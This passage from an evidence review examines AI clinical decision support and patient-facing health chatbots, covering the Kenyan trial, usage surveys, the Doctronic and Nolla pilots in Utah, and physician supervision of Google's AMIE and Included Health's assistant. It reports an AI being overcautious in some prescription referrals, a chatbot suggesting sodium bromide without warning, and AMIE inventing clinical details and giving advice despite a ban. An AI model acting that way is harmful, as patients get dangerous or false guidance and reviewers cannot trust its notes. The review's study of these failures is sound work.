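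The researchers also gave the notes of 59 patients to senior doctors at a university hospital who had not met the patients. These doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 47% of the revised ones. The physicians who had seen the patients found no significant improvement. The researchers had picked these patients because the physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large change, so the figures do not apply to all patients. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more treatment. The senior doctors may have better understood the long-term risks, or the physicians may have known that some patients were unlikely to take another drug.

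Reviewers in both Penda studies worked mainly from notes, as the senior doctors in Kano did. The Penda studies may therefore have overstated the gains in diagnosis and treatment, although the Kano study was much smaller and used a different tool with less experienced staff. Abaluck and colleagues also gave the AI the symptoms that the physician had recorded. This improved its advice, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

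### Would GPs benefit as much?

GPs train for longer than clinical officers and probably make fewer of the mistakes that AI Consult is meant to catch. If so, a larger share of its warnings would be false alarms. In the Spanish experiment, too, the weakest GPs gained the most. Richard Riley, a statistician on the Kenyan trial, says in the University of Birmingham announcement that richer countries with high standards of care need their own evaluation.

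The patients also differ. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the trial (1.5%) were over 55, but many European GPs spend much of the day with older people who have several diseases and take many medicines. Checking for dangerous drug combinations or test results that nobody followed up might help these patients more than checking the treatment of a fever. Software would have to read the whole record to do that, whereas AI Consult mostly checks the notes of the current visit.

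GPs' working habits could also reduce the benefit. Penda had to coach its clinicians to type their notes during the visit, because some wrote them after the patient had gone to collect medicines. A GP who finishes the notes at the end of the morning would get the AI's warning too late to act on it during the visit.

Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found only ten studies of AI decision support with real patients published by the end of 2025, none of which used a language model. The clearest gain came from software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), which raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. A program that searched records for signs of dementia did not increase diagnoses when clinicians used it alone. The electrocardiogram software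 gave doctors a finding they could not easily have made themselves, whereas a tool like AI Consult mostly checks what the clinician has already written.

Only two of the ten studies measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. Asthma attacks in children were about as common with the software as without it. Among patients with muscle and joint pain, 60% improved in everyday function when their physiotherapist had AI advice, compared with 70% when the physiotherapist did not. A second review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, found that five of its 11 studies reported any effect on patients.

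A trial with GPs could avoid some of the Kenyan trial's problems. Researchers could randomise whole practices, so that colleagues with and without the tool do not work side by side. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* did this with 19 practices in the English West Midlands. Researchers could also choose an outcome that is more common than treatment failure and closer to the clinician's decision, such as whether patients whose symptoms meet the threshold for urgent cancer referral are urgently referred. GPs often missed those referrals in the English vignette studies. If a tool raised the share referred from 50% to 60%, about 400 such patients per group would be enough to detect the increase, before allowing for clustering, although finding them would mean screening many thousands of visits.

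## AI used by patients without a clinician: surveys, incident reports and early services

Penda's clinicians could ignore AI Consult, and their patients never saw it. Far more people now ask a chatbot about their health without a clinician, and a few services have begun to let AI assess patients or renew prescriptions. Researchers know less about these uses than about tests on written cases, because nobody checks most of the advice or finds out what people did with it.

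### How many people ask, and about what

The largest figures come from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day and that one in four of its 800 million regular users does so each week. OpenAI took these numbers from message data, so they do not depend on people's memories. However, they cover much more than symptoms, including nearly two million messages a week about health insurance.

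Surveys differ widely on how many American adults use AI for health information. A West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 found that one in four, equivalent to 66 million people, had used AI for information or advice about physical or mental health (West Health, 2026). *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health research organisation KFF, puts the figure at 32% over the past year. OpenAI's own survey found three in five over the past three months.

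The three-month figure is nearly twice the one-year figure, although it should be lower because it covers a shorter period. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted any AI tool used for "health or healthcare", which could include help with a bill, while KFF counted chatbots used for health information. The surveys may also have reached different kinds of people.

Only some of the people who use AI for health questions ask about symptoms. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that 55% of the users in OpenAI's survey had checked or explored symptoms, which would be a third of all adults. Gallup found that 38% of users had researched a diagnosis or medical condition, which would be about one adult in ten. More had asked about the side effects of medicines (46%) or for help understanding medical information (44%).

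### When they ask, and what they do next

OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. This is weak evidence that people turn to ChatGPT because the clinic is closed, since a clinic that opens for those nine hours on weekdays is open for only 45 of the week's 168 hours. If people sent messages evenly through the week, 73% would fall outside clinic hours. People who are awake for 16 hours a day spend about 60% of their waking time outside clinic hours, so health conversations are at most modestly more common in the evenings and at weekends than waking hours alone would predict.

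About four in ten people who used AI for health advice wanted help outside business hours, according to PBS, and about two in ten had no time for an appointment, felt that a clinician had dismissed them in the past, or were too embarrassed to talk to a person. HealthDay (2026) reports that 27% of recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not. In a KFF poll, younger and poorer people were more likely to say that they had used AI because they could not afford care or get access to it.

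More than half of the recent AI users in the West Health survey used AI to research questions before or after seeing a doctor, so for them it complemented the visit. But 14% of recent users told Gallup that AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, which is inconsistent with its estimate of 66 million recent users, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.

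Even the lower number is large. Many of those visits would have changed nothing, because most symptoms that people take to a GP clear up. If one in a hundred of the nine million needed prompt care, AI advice would have kept 90,000 such people from a doctor in a month. Nobody has measured the actual share. A full account would also count the people who saw a doctor only because AI persuaded them to.

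People who ask AI about mental health seem the least likely to follow up with a professional. JUCM's *One-Third of Adults Use AI For Health, Avoiding Professional Care* reports that 58% of them did not. KFF found that most people who use AI are confident they can tell true health information from false, and suggests this may be why few check it. That confidence is probably misplaced, because participants in the Oxford trial were little better than chance at picking the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions.

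### Disclaimers and success stories

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health, its consumer product launched in January 2026, is not for diagnosis or treatment. That month, the company published the story of Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue. Santoso typed the symptoms into ChatGPT and got a warning of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. A blood pressure reading confirmed the danger, the mother went to hospital, and she has recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye.

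Telling someone with sudden vision loss that they may be having a stroke is triage, and close to diagnosis, even with a disclaimer. People who learn about ChatGPT from such stories will reasonably expect it to recognise emergencies. The disclaimer may limit the company's responsibility, but it is unlikely to stop people from asking about their symptoms.

The story is good evidence that ChatGPT can help, because the family checked its warning with a measurement. OpenAI chose the case, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT helps. A nurse on a telephone advice line would also have treated sudden vision loss as an emergency. ChatGPT improved on the family's judgement, which is a lower standard than a GP's.

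### Reports of harm

Reports of harm have the same weakness in reverse. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide poisoning made him paranoid, and he began hallucinating soon after he arrived at hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT a similar question, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. A 2024 article in Wiener klinische Wochenschrift described a patient who relied on ChatGPT's explanation of symptoms and sought treatment late. The symptoms came from a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary loss of blood supply to the brain and a warning sign of stroke.

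Case reports like these establish that a failure is possible and often show how it happens. ChatGPT answered the man in Seattle as if he had asked a chemistry question, whereas a pharmacist would have asked why he wanted to know. The reports cannot show how common such failures are. If ChatGPT led one in a million of its daily health users into serious harm, 40 people would be harmed each day and nearly 15,000 each year, and hardly any of them would appear in a medical journal. A handful of published cases is therefore compatible with harm being either extremely rare or fairly common. The reports also cannot show what the patient would have done without the chatbot. The man with the salt substitute might have found the same idea on a website.

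In *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, the American patient-safety non-profit ECRI ranks chatbots first among the health technology hazards of 2026 and notes that regulators do not treat chatbots as medical devices. ECRI chooses its hazards using incident investigations, databases of reported problems and its own device tests.

In one of ECRI's tests, a chatbot wrongly approved a placement that would have left the patient at risk of burns, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*. A clinician is more likely than a patient to ask that question, and the ranking covers misuse by both. ECRI tested only general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and left out products built for health, including ChatGPT Health, according to Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards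 for 2026*. The ranking is a judgement about what hospitals and patients should worry about first. It does not mean that chatbots have injured more people than the hazards below them, and it does not weigh the injuries against the benefits.

### Doctronic's comparison with clinicians

Doctronic, a New York company, makes a chatbot that questions patients and proposes a diagnosis and treatment. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Doctronic staff, compares the chatbot's conclusions with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 consecutive remote urgent care visits. The main diagnosis matched in 81% of visits, and the treatment plans were consistent in 99.2%. The company summarises the results in *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test*.

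Unlike most studies of diagnosis, this one involved real patients with ordinary complaints. The AI and the clinician disagreed on the main diagnosis in about 95 visits but on treatment in only four, so in at least 91 visits they reached different diagnoses and compatible plans. This is common in general practice, where rest, fluids and a warning about when to come back suit many illnesses, so agreement on treatment was easy to achieve.

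Agreement between the AI and the clinicians also does not show that either was right, because nobody established what the patients had. As in the Boston study of AMIE, the AI's assessment may have influenced the clinicians if they read it before making their own. The study covered 500 visits, mostly for minor problems, so it could include very few of the dangerous illnesses for which a missed diagnosis matters most. The company's two founders co-wrote the paper.

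Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed officials in Utah and convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely. Renewing a prescription differs from diagnosing a new illness because the doctor has already chosen the drug, and the question is whether anything has changed.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

American states decide who may prescribe, and none of them lets a program do it. A Utah office can temporarily waive a state rule for one company to learn whether the rule should change. On 6 January 2026, Utah announced the first such waiver to let AI take part in decisions about renewing medicines (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

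A patient with a long-term condition goes to Doctronic's website, proves their identity and existing prescription, and answers the AI's questions. If the AI finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. About 190 drugs are eligible, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, but not controlled substances, injections or drugs for attention disorders. The AI is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose, and the patient has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. IT Brief UK reports a price of $4 per renewal.

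The pilot has three phases, which Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describe:

1. A physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacist, and the company reviews 10% of them.
3. The company reviews a random sample.

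Originally, Doctronic could apply to leave the first phase after 250 renewals in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines and has removed two drugs from the list. One of them, flecainide, treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones.

#### The first five months

The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a physician. Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two approved 97% of all recommended renewals. The physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the requests it referred.

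| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | At least one physician agreed | 698 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Right to pass on | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Too cautious | 87 |

The AI made about four times as many overcautious decisions as doubtful renewals, which is better than the reverse. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. Doing so would reduce overcautious decisions but probably increase doubtful renewals.

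In the first phase, a physician stops the 22 doubtful renewals. In the second, the company would look at about two of them, after the patient had received the drug. Most of the 22 would probably do little harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, records no serious safety incidents in about three months. Doctronic itself analysed the disagreements between the AI and physicians for the state, and rated their risk from none to minor-to-moderate.

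The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician would not have known about it and would have counted the renewal as appropriate. An independent reviewer with the patient's full record could catch this. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, an outside evaluation has begun and the state has tightened its requirements on health records.

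#### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. The 11 signatories had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement, because the dose may need changing, side effects may have appeared or a new drug may interact with the old one. They wrote that patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) said that Doctronic, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

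The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The two sides also disagree about what standard the AI should meet. The board compared it with a careful reassessment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether the pilot should require access to health records, uses as its benchmark the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. If a busy doctor often approves a renewal after a glance at the list of medicines, an AI that asks about side effects every time might be safer. Neither side has tested this by giving the same requests to the AI and to ordinary practices.

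Relations between the office and the board have since improved, and they now have a joint working group. Federal regulators seem unlikely to step in, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

iatroX's *Doctronic + Utah's AI Prescription Pilot (2026)* (2026) found that the pilot's first phase was still in force on the state's register on 5 October, nine months after launch. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and the state has to decide on any extension. The published results therefore describe AI prescribing with human sign-off, and none yet cover AI prescribing alone.

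### First prescriptions for acne

Utah has since authorised similar renewal pilots by two other companies, Legion Health and August AI. In October 2026 it also allowed an AI to start treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the service, an app from Nolla Health for adults with acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and within 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Prices start at $4.99 a month.

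This is closer to a GP's work than a renewal is, because the AI assesses a new problem and chooses the drug. To keep the risk low, the state lets the app prescribe only creams and similar skin treatments, and the app must turn away patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must each approve every prescription. For up to 500 more, a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. Later, a physician will check a 10% sample each month, along with every side effect.

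To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians and no serious adverse events. A hundred patients without such an event would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, as were AMIE's 100 supervised chats. The test is probably sufficient for a skin cream, since serious reactions are rare and the physicians will catch most wrong diagnoses. It would be far too weak for chest pain, and the state has kept emergency and acute care out of its pilots.

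### When the alternative is no doctor

Officials and companies in Utah defend these services mainly by pointing to people who cannot get care. The Utah Department of Commerce says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Preliminary figures from OPLR, the state's licensing review office, show that primary care physicians per head fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024, while the number of specialists rose by 18%. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. His figures come from a company describing its own market, but few doctors would dispute that patients run out of drugs because they cannot get an appointment.

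OpenAI makes the same case with what it calls hospital deserts, places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, which it says send ChatGPT over 580,000 health messages a week. That number is uncertain, because OpenAI's state counts for a whole month add up to only about 555,000. Either way, these places account for little of the use. OpenAI's percentages for each state make sense only as the share of that state's health messages that come from deserts, and the highest is 4%, for Wyoming. Distance from a hospital is also a poor measure of whether someone can see a GP.

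KFF found that 19% of people who used AI for health information named the cost of a visit as a major reason, and 18% the lack of a regular doctor. The argument based on lack of access to a doctor therefore applies to perhaps a fifth to a third of these users, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

A chatbot that helps people without a doctor may not help everyone else, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people have an emergency and 20 of them have no doctor. On their own, those 20 would fail to recognise the emergency 40% of the time. GPs miss 5% of the emergencies among the other 80, and a chatbot misses 10% among anyone who uses it. Without the chatbot, 8 + 4 = 12 emergencies are missed. If only the 20 rely on it, 2 + 4 = 6 are missed. If all 100 rely on it, 10 are missed, and most of the gain is lost. A chatbot that missed 15% would more than halve the misses among people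 without a doctor, but if everyone used it, more emergencies would be missed than with no chatbot at all. A service meant for people without a doctor can therefore do harm if it is so cheap and convenient that others use it instead of seeing a GP.

The example also assumes that the chatbot does better than people alone. The Oxford trial found that 2024 models had no such advantage over a search engine and the NHS website. Newer models that ask questions may do better, but no trial has shown this in people who lack a doctor.

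The strongest evidence for AI acting alone comes from a much narrower task, adjusting insulin doses. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes did this with the help of a voice-based AI. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days with standard care from a physician. This was presumably because the AI could adjust the dose more often than a patient can get an appointment, not because it had more knowledge of insulin than the doctors. Renewing a prescription is more like this task than a first consultation about a new symptom is.

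Four advocates of medical AI expect it to run some clinical work by itself by 2030, according to a summary of their paper by epocrates, a reference service for doctors. Nearly all their data come from vignettes and simulations. One of the four runs a company that offers AI clinics, and another has invested in it.

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians take the opposite side, holding that AI should support doctors and not replace them. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper oversight by a physician put patients at risk, because medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability". Doctors also have an interest in keeping the work, but the Utah board's point about missed side effects is still valid. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a physician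 at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks that AI should have to meet standards as rigorous as the years of training and testing that doctors go through.

For a patient who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, a renewal without an examination is very likely better than no renewal. The number of Doctronic customers in that position is unknown. Some may prefer a $4 chat to a visit at which a nurse would have taken their blood pressure. The state has scheduled most of its measures of benefit for the later phases of the pilot, so it cannot yet say how many lapses in treatment the service has prevented or how many check-ups it has replaced.

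## Who supervises the AI, and who answers for its errors

Every service that lets AI talk to patients has to decide, within legal limits, how closely a clinician checks it. Utah, for example, plans to relax physicians' checks on AI prescribing in stages.

### What each kind of supervision catches

| Supervision | When a clinician looks | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Clinician's time |
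|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | During the chat | Dangerous advice and emergencies, before the patient acts | Facts that nobody asks about | The whole chat |
| Sign-off | After the chat, before any advice | Wrong diagnoses and plans | An emergency during the wait | Some minutes per patient |
| Automatic hand-over | When software detects a warning sign | Emergencies the software recognises | Emergencies it does not recognise | Flagged patients only |
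| Sample review | Days or weeks later | Errors that recur | Most single errors | A small share of cases |
| None | Never | Nothing, unless someone complains | Everything else | None |

The Boston physicians who watched AMIE's chats practised the strictest kind of supervision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser version at the telehealth company Alan. Its chatbot, Mo, excludes high-risk conversations. A GP must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the chat. Afterwards, the GP reads the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. One GP can follow several chats this way, but a patient could act on a wrong reply before the GP reaches it.

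Automatic hand-over needs the fewest clinicians for the protection it gives. In India, the chatbot ASHABot answers questions from community health workers and passes those it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This works if the software detects the cases it cannot handle. ChatGPT Health often listed the asthma patient's warning signs and still advised waiting, so a hand-over triggered by its own assessment would probably have failed too. A separate program that monitors the chat is safer, provided it does not make the same mistakes.

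Reviewing a sample of an AI's cases protects future patients more than current ones. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 requests a month, makes a particular serious error in one of every 500, and a physician reads 10% of the requests. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the first month's two errors is 19% (1 − 0.9²). Over a year the chance rises to 92%, but by then the error has reached about 24 patients.

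### Google's study of physician sign-off

Vedadi and colleagues at Google built a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but may not give individual advice. This includes diagnosing the patient's problem and recommending tests, drugs, referrals or lifestyle changes tailored to them. When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry and replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities.

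The system uses three agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The dialogue agent takes a broad history, asks questions to separate the likely diagnoses, then summarises the history and invites corrections. Its instructions forbid advice, but because the model is trained to be helpful, it may still give some when an anxious patient presses for an answer. A guardrail agent therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice, up to three times. After the chat, the third agent writes a note and drafts a message to the patient.

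The physician reviews all this on a screen that Google designed with ten outpatient doctors. The transcript is on the left, the note is in the middle and the draft message is on the right. The note has the four parts doctors commonly use: what the patient reports, what can be measured, the assessment and the plan. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

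Google tested the system by text chat with patient actors on 60 scenarios. Each actor played a scenario three times, once with AMIE, once with a primary care physician a few years into practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 clinicians, who were under the same ban on advice. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, served as reviewers. They did not know who had held the chat, and Google told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. A separate panel of 19 physicians rated the results.

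| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats that kept to the ban on advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Red-flag questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Expected next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
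| Overall quality after review rated good | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Another Gemini model graded the diagnoses and next steps, which may have favoured AMIE. The human groups were also doing an unfamiliar job without training. Medical students learn to link their questions to a diagnosis, and the physicians in particular struggled not to share their diagnoses with patients. Before the reviewer had seen the case, one told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood tests were on order. Vedadi and colleagues accept that they built the workflow around the AI, so the table is weak evidence of how these clinicians perform in a clinic.

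The ban on individual advice is hard to define. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns of earlier AMIE chats for individual advice, they agreed on 80% of them. Read literally, the rule would stop AMIE from telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. A clinic that used sign-off would need an exception for emergencies, or an automatic hand-over running alongside it.

#### What the reviewers changed

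The reviewing physicians thought that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant edit. Yet their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Their edits improved the human groups' diagnoses more often, in 12 scenarios for the physician group and 10 for the other group. The dermatology physicians who worked with CORA also worsened more of a strong AI's diagnoses than they improved.

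Some of that result comes from how the panel scored the edits. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's long notes by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, which a rater might mark down even though the patient loses nothing. AMIE's scores were also high to begin with, so edits could lower them more than raise them. The edits did improve follow-up arrangements, and interviews and a reading of the notes indicated that reviewers reliably corrected invented details. The rate of invented details was 12.5% for AMIE, 21% for the physicians, and 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In one case AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then treated the absence of that pain as a reason to think an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A reviewer who read only the note would have had no reason to doubt this.

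The panel approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of AMIE's cases, and in even fewer of the cases handled by either human group. Reviewers complained that they could not ask the patient questions. A GP who can phone the patient should do better, but each call uses up some of the time that sign-off saves.

### Included Health's assistant

In July 2026, Included Health, the American company planning a randomised trial with Google, published a paper in *NEJM Catalyst* on a hand-over system in use. Its staff wrote the paper, so the results are the company's assessment of its own product. Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* summarises the paper.

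Included Health's assistant runs on GPT-4 and gives health information without diagnosing. Before launch, the team listed ways the system could fail and had people try to break it. A risk classifier sorts each question as standard, high-risk or emergency. The assistant answers standard questions, and people handle the rest. For seven weeks between June and August 2025, the company offered the assistant to half of its patients, and physicians, nurses and a pharmacist read every clinical chat daily. Patients rated the experience about as highly as the comparison group did, according to Included Health (2026).

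The reviewers judged 96% of replies clinically accurate and found no unaddressed safety risks. The saving comes from the classifier, which sent 65% fewer standard questions straight to staff than before. However, it classified and routed only 80% of questions appropriately. The direction of those errors matters more than their number, because answering a dangerous question automatically could delay urgent care, while sending a harmless one to a nurse wastes a few minutes.

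The guardrail failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases. The company reports that the assistant still gave accurate guidance in these cases and directed the patient to appropriate care. That is reassuring over seven weeks, but at the same rate a service with 10,000 high-risk chats a year would have about 170 such cases, and in each one the patient's safety would depend on the assistant alone. The team also trained the classifier on only 200 earlier chats. If one chat in a hundred were an emergency, the training set would have contained about two.

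Reviewing every chat daily was a good way to test the system because staff could contact a patient within a day of a bad answer, but it would be expensive to continue. If the company later reviews only a sample, the pilot's safety record will no longer apply to the service.

### How much physician time supervision saves

Consider a GP with a three-hour session and 15-minute visits, and an AI whose chats also last 15 minutes.

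| Arrangement | GP minutes per patient | Patients per session |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visit | 15 | 12 |
| Live supervision, one chat at a time | 15 | 12 |
| Five-minute sign-off | 5 | 36 |
| Five-minute sign-off, and one patient in five also needs a visit | 8 | 22 |
| Sign-off at the speed in Google's study | 9 | 20 |
| The same, and 7% of patients also need a visit | 10 | 18 |

Live supervision saves no clinician time, and it takes extra time if the patient then sees a clinician anyway, as in Boston. A five-minute sign-off lets a clinician handle three times as many patients, but the gain shrinks quickly as more of them need a visit, and it disappears when two thirds do.

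The last two rows are closer to the evidence. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% as long as physicians' full text consultations in the first AMIE study. The two studies involved different doctors, and text consultations are slow, so the saving against a face-to-face visit could be smaller. Reviewers also spent slightly longer on AMIE's cases than on the human groups' cases because AMIE's notes were longer, so shorter notes might reduce the review time.

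Faster review is useful only if the GP still catches errors. In the earlier example, the AI erred in 5% of cases and the GP corrected 60% of those errors, leaving 2%. Suppose the same GP errs in 3% of ordinary visits. Sign-off is then as accurate as a visit only if the GP catches at least 40% of the AI's errors, or more if the GP also wrongly changes some correct decisions. If hurrying cuts the catch rate to 20%, the error rate is 4%, and a session of 36 patients produces about 1.4 wrong decisions, compared with 0.4 in a session of 12 ordinary visits. That might still be acceptable if the other 24 patients would otherwise have seen nobody, but not if they would have seen a GP the next day.

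Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the AI's errors over time. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, runs a programme in which it tests AI products with companies. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that users tend to check an AI less closely once they know it is accurate, so human oversight may not stay equally effective. A clinic could measure the decline by adding invented cases with known errors to the reviewer's queue, as researchers do in experiments on automation bias. This would take a few minutes a session and would show whether five minutes per patient is enough.

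### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, the rules depend mainly on what the maker intends the software to do. Two products built on the same language model can therefore be subject to quite different legal requirements.

#### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software meant for diagnosis or treatment. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026), both by law firms, set out the conditions. The software must:

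- not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing;
- work with medical information, such as a patient's notes;
- give its recommendations to a health professional;
- let the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions. Before then, software that gave only one recommendation fell outside the exemption. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter note that the FDA does not define this term. The agency also dropped its position that support for time-critical decisions automatically makes software a device, according to National Law Review.

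A program like Penda's AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes and explains its warnings, might well qualify for the exemption. But the condition that clinicians can check the basis for the program's advice is weaker protection than it sounds, as the dermatology physicians' trust in CORA's sources showed.

The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing device policies apply to patient-facing software that meets the definition of a device. A chatbot sold to diagnose rashes would meet that definition. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that it never intended the product for diagnosis, even though millions of people use it that way.

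The FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or images. In August it requested comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026), and patients, providers and device companies sent hundreds (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The discussion paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. A tool that briefs a GP about sore throats would rank low on that scale, and one that treats chest pain without a clinician would rank very high, which fits the evidence on where AI is safest. Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, since the states license doctors (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*).

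#### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA judges that intention from the instructions, labelling and advertising. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the agency took the view that a general-purpose model whose developer makes no medical claims is unlikely to be a device, while one adapted for medical use probably is.

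According to the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance on software that listens to consultations and writes notes, a maker cannot rely on a "not for diagnosis" disclaimer if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including on its website. If the same rule applied to chatbots, the success stories that companies publish, such as OpenAI's account of a possible stroke, could carry legal weight. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the United States, it did not offer the product in the UK or the EU. It told Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, that it first had to work through extra compliance measures.

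Under the same guidance, software that only summarises a conversation between a clinician and a patient is not a device, but it becomes one if it also suggests diagnoses. By analogy, the pre-visit history that AMIE collected in Boston might fall outside the rules, whereas its list of possible diagnoses would fall inside. Even the history is a borderline case, because the AI chooses the questions as well as recording the answers. A summary that omits a red flag can also harm a patient, even if it names no disease.

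Makers of devices in the lowest British class, Class I, can declare for themselves that their products comply, but an independent body must certify devices in Class IIa and above. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many AI products have entered the market through self-declaration. The EU's 2017 device regulation, which also applies in Northern Ireland, is stricter. It puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa at least, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The same triage program could therefore need outside certification in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

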